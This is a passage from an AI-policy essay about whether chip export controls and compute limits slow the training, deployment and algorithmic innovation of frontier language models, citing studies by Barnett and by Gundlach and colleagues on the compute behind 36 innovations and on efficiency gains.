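
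### Training a model and running it

Whether chips are a bottleneck depends on whether the task is training a leading model, running one or inventing the methods behind it. Training takes by far the most hardware. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that each chip performed about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of its maximum. At that rate, ignoring memory limits, training would take the following times with different numbers of chips.

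| Chips | GPT-2's compute, about 10²¹ | DeepSeek-V3-Base, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | A model of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 days | 37 years | 1,100 years |
| 750 | 1 hour | 5 months | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 5 minutes | 11 days | 11 months |

A company that rented just under 750 chips, the new American limit, could train something like V3-Base in five months but would need twelve years to train a model that took 10²⁶ operations. Several Chinese firms had each obtained 10,000 H200s, enough to train the larger model in under a year. The limit is therefore an obstacle to training at the frontier, though not to training a model that was impressive at the end of 2024.

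Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues thought that one copy of a leading model might need only a few dozen. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. Anyone with the weights and one such server can use R1, and export controls are unlikely to keep a single server out of a country.

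Hardware still limits how many copies of a model someone can run. At eight chips per copy, a user with 750 chips could run about 93 copies of R1. This may be plenty for writing malicious software but too few for a company that wants to serve a hundred million customers, or for a government that wants thousands of copies to do research. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that running models already accounted for 80% to 90% of AI computing at some large companies. A chip shortage would therefore limit large-scale use of AI more than small-scale misuse of a stolen or downloaded model.

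### The compute behind 36 innovations

The compute needed to invent methods matters most for research secrecy, because outsiders without enough of it could not rediscover a secret method, just as physicists without uranium-235 could not measure its properties. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first study to measure how much compute such inventions took.

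Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. He took them from the published accounts of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it, adding up the operations used to train every model in the paper and estimating the combined speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed if a government had limited their compute.

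About half of the methods behind two of the best open models of their time would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, which fit in one server. The two limits were tested separately, so a government that imposed both might have blocked somewhat more than half of the methods. But even these extremely strict limits would have let many of them through.

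The Transformer, the network design on which nearly all large language models now rely, was one of the innovations that needed little computing power. In 2017, its inventors at Google used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 chip is about twelve times as fast as that machine.

Some innovations needed many chips but hardly any operations. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Its developers had to show that the chips worked together, but they did not have to train a model to the end. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these give mathematically the same result as the method they replace, only faster, so a short test is enough.

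Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Barnett calculates that if both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that use a negligible number of operations, about 10²⁴ operations. A limit at that level might slow research, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train leading models in 2025. A thousand H100s is also slightly more than the new American rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence.

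Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty that would restrict AI research as well as chips. His result supports their view that chip controls are not enough, but he openly acknowledges its weaknesses.

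The most important limitation of published compute figures is that papers report successes. Researchers may have run many failed experiments first, so the figures are a lower bound on the compute they used. Eight chips could do all the operations of GPT-2's training in about four days. If failures multiplied the total by 100, the same chips would need a little over a year. Failures could therefore make research on a small cluster very slow, but not impossible.

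The study also leaves out the earlier research each innovation built on and later papers that tested whether it worked in larger models. It does not cover the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have taken more compute to develop. Some papers did not give enough detail for an estimate. The list also probably overstates the Chinese share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett found in V3. But most of the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a strict limit, they would use smaller models, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for different kinds of innovation. The discoveries might therefore have been possible with less compute than the published figures.

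Barnett covered only pretraining, not the kind of reinforcement learning used to train o1 and R1. DeepSeek has since reported that training R1 took a total of about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of the total for V3. A rival that already had a strong base model could have done the same work in about eight days with 750 chips, but would have needed two years with eight. These figures also exclude any failed attempts that came before.

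Even so, the study shows that ideas in AI depend much less on scarce hardware than measurements of uranium-235 did. In 1940 a physicist without enriched uranium could do only limited work. Eight H100s cost too much for most private buyers, but a small company can easily afford them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

### Innovations that pay off at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but some mattered far more than others. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the compute. To find out which innovations mattered most, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed or replaced individual innovations in small models and measured how much more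 compute the models then needed.

Most of the innovations tested gave an improvement of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from the change to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even with estimates from other research for untested innovations, the total could account for less than a factor of 100 of the 22,000-fold improvement at small scale.

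They then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the gap arose because the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, a type of network called an LSTM, grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a factor of 352.

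The other innovation that mattered more at scale was a change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues put the benefit at 3.7 times for a 2023 budget. All the innovations that worked equally well at every scale contributed another 2.6 times:

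352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The more exact figure is 3,360, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ operations would have seen a total improvement of perhaps 20 times, less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

If this is right, new algorithms help companies with many chips much more than companies with few, and a researcher with a small cluster may miss an important discovery because its benefit looks small until someone tries it in a large model. For example, later studies traced the mistake in OpenAI's 2020 advice partly to the small size of the models in its experiments.

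The Transformer is a less convincing example. Barnett's figures show that its inventors needed only one machine, and an eightfold gain is hard to miss. The two studies are compatible if small clusters often suffice to make a discovery but large ones are needed for its full benefit. A chip shortage would then do little to prevent the rediscovery of a secret method, but it would limit what the rediscoverer could do with the method.

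The estimates also rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues used to measure the trend had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion for each token. They did not test improvements in training data, and they stopped at 2023, before reasoning models. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap, since nobody has put as much effort into scaling LSTMs as Transformers. Their finding that two innovations dominate held when they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are less certain.

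### How fast efficiency loosens the bottleneck

Better algorithms weaken the compute bottleneck as the centrifuge weakened the enrichment bottleneck, though gradually. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a developer needs the original amount divided by rᵗ. After three years, the requirement is 27 times lower if r is 3 and 216 times lower if r is 6.

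Gundlach and colleagues estimate r at about 2.1 for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated about 3 for much the same period, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that bias in the data may have inflated the total improvement tenfold, which would bring the yearly rate down to about 2. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4. A rate of 6 is possible if reasoning methods count. Another estimate equates the change to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. One such jump in three years, combined with steady improvement of 3 times a year, gives a total improvement of 270 times, or about 6.5 times a year. But reasoning models achieve this by using much more compute each time they answer, so part of the compute requirement moves from training to running the model.

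The figures in the table depend heavily on the rate. The third column starts from the 37 years that eight chips would need to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. The last column is for a developer with a hundredth of the compute that a given ability now requires.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Total fall after three years | Time for eight chips to match V3-Base with the methods of three years later | Wait for a developer with 1/100 of the compute |
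|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 9 times | 4 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 17 months | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 64 times | 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2 months | 2.6 years |

These figures assume that the developer gets every improvement as soon as anyone does, and that past rates continue. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Small developers may benefit less from improvements, and the measured rate depends heavily on the starting point. One modern type of Transformer seems to have improved by 63% a year as models grew when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

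The usual reply is that the leading models keep improving too. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, or 69 times in three years. At the middle rate of improvement, a company with a fixed stock of chips can do 27 times more with it after three years. But the leaders get the same improvements and also have 69 times as much compute, so the company falls further behind even as its models get better.

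If a government wants to stay ahead of a rival army, the gap matters, and chip controls can preserve it for as long as the rival lacks chips. A lead offers little protection against someone using AI to make a biological weapon, because the ability required stays the same while the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may delay the spread of an ability without preventing it, and suggest using the time to prepare.

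The leaders may also be unable to keep increasing their compute at this rate. Sastry and colleagues cite a projection that, if earlier trends continued, training one leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of America's gross domestic product, a share similar to that of the Apollo programme each year. If companies don't spend that much, their lead in compute will stop growing, and developers with fewer chips may catch up.
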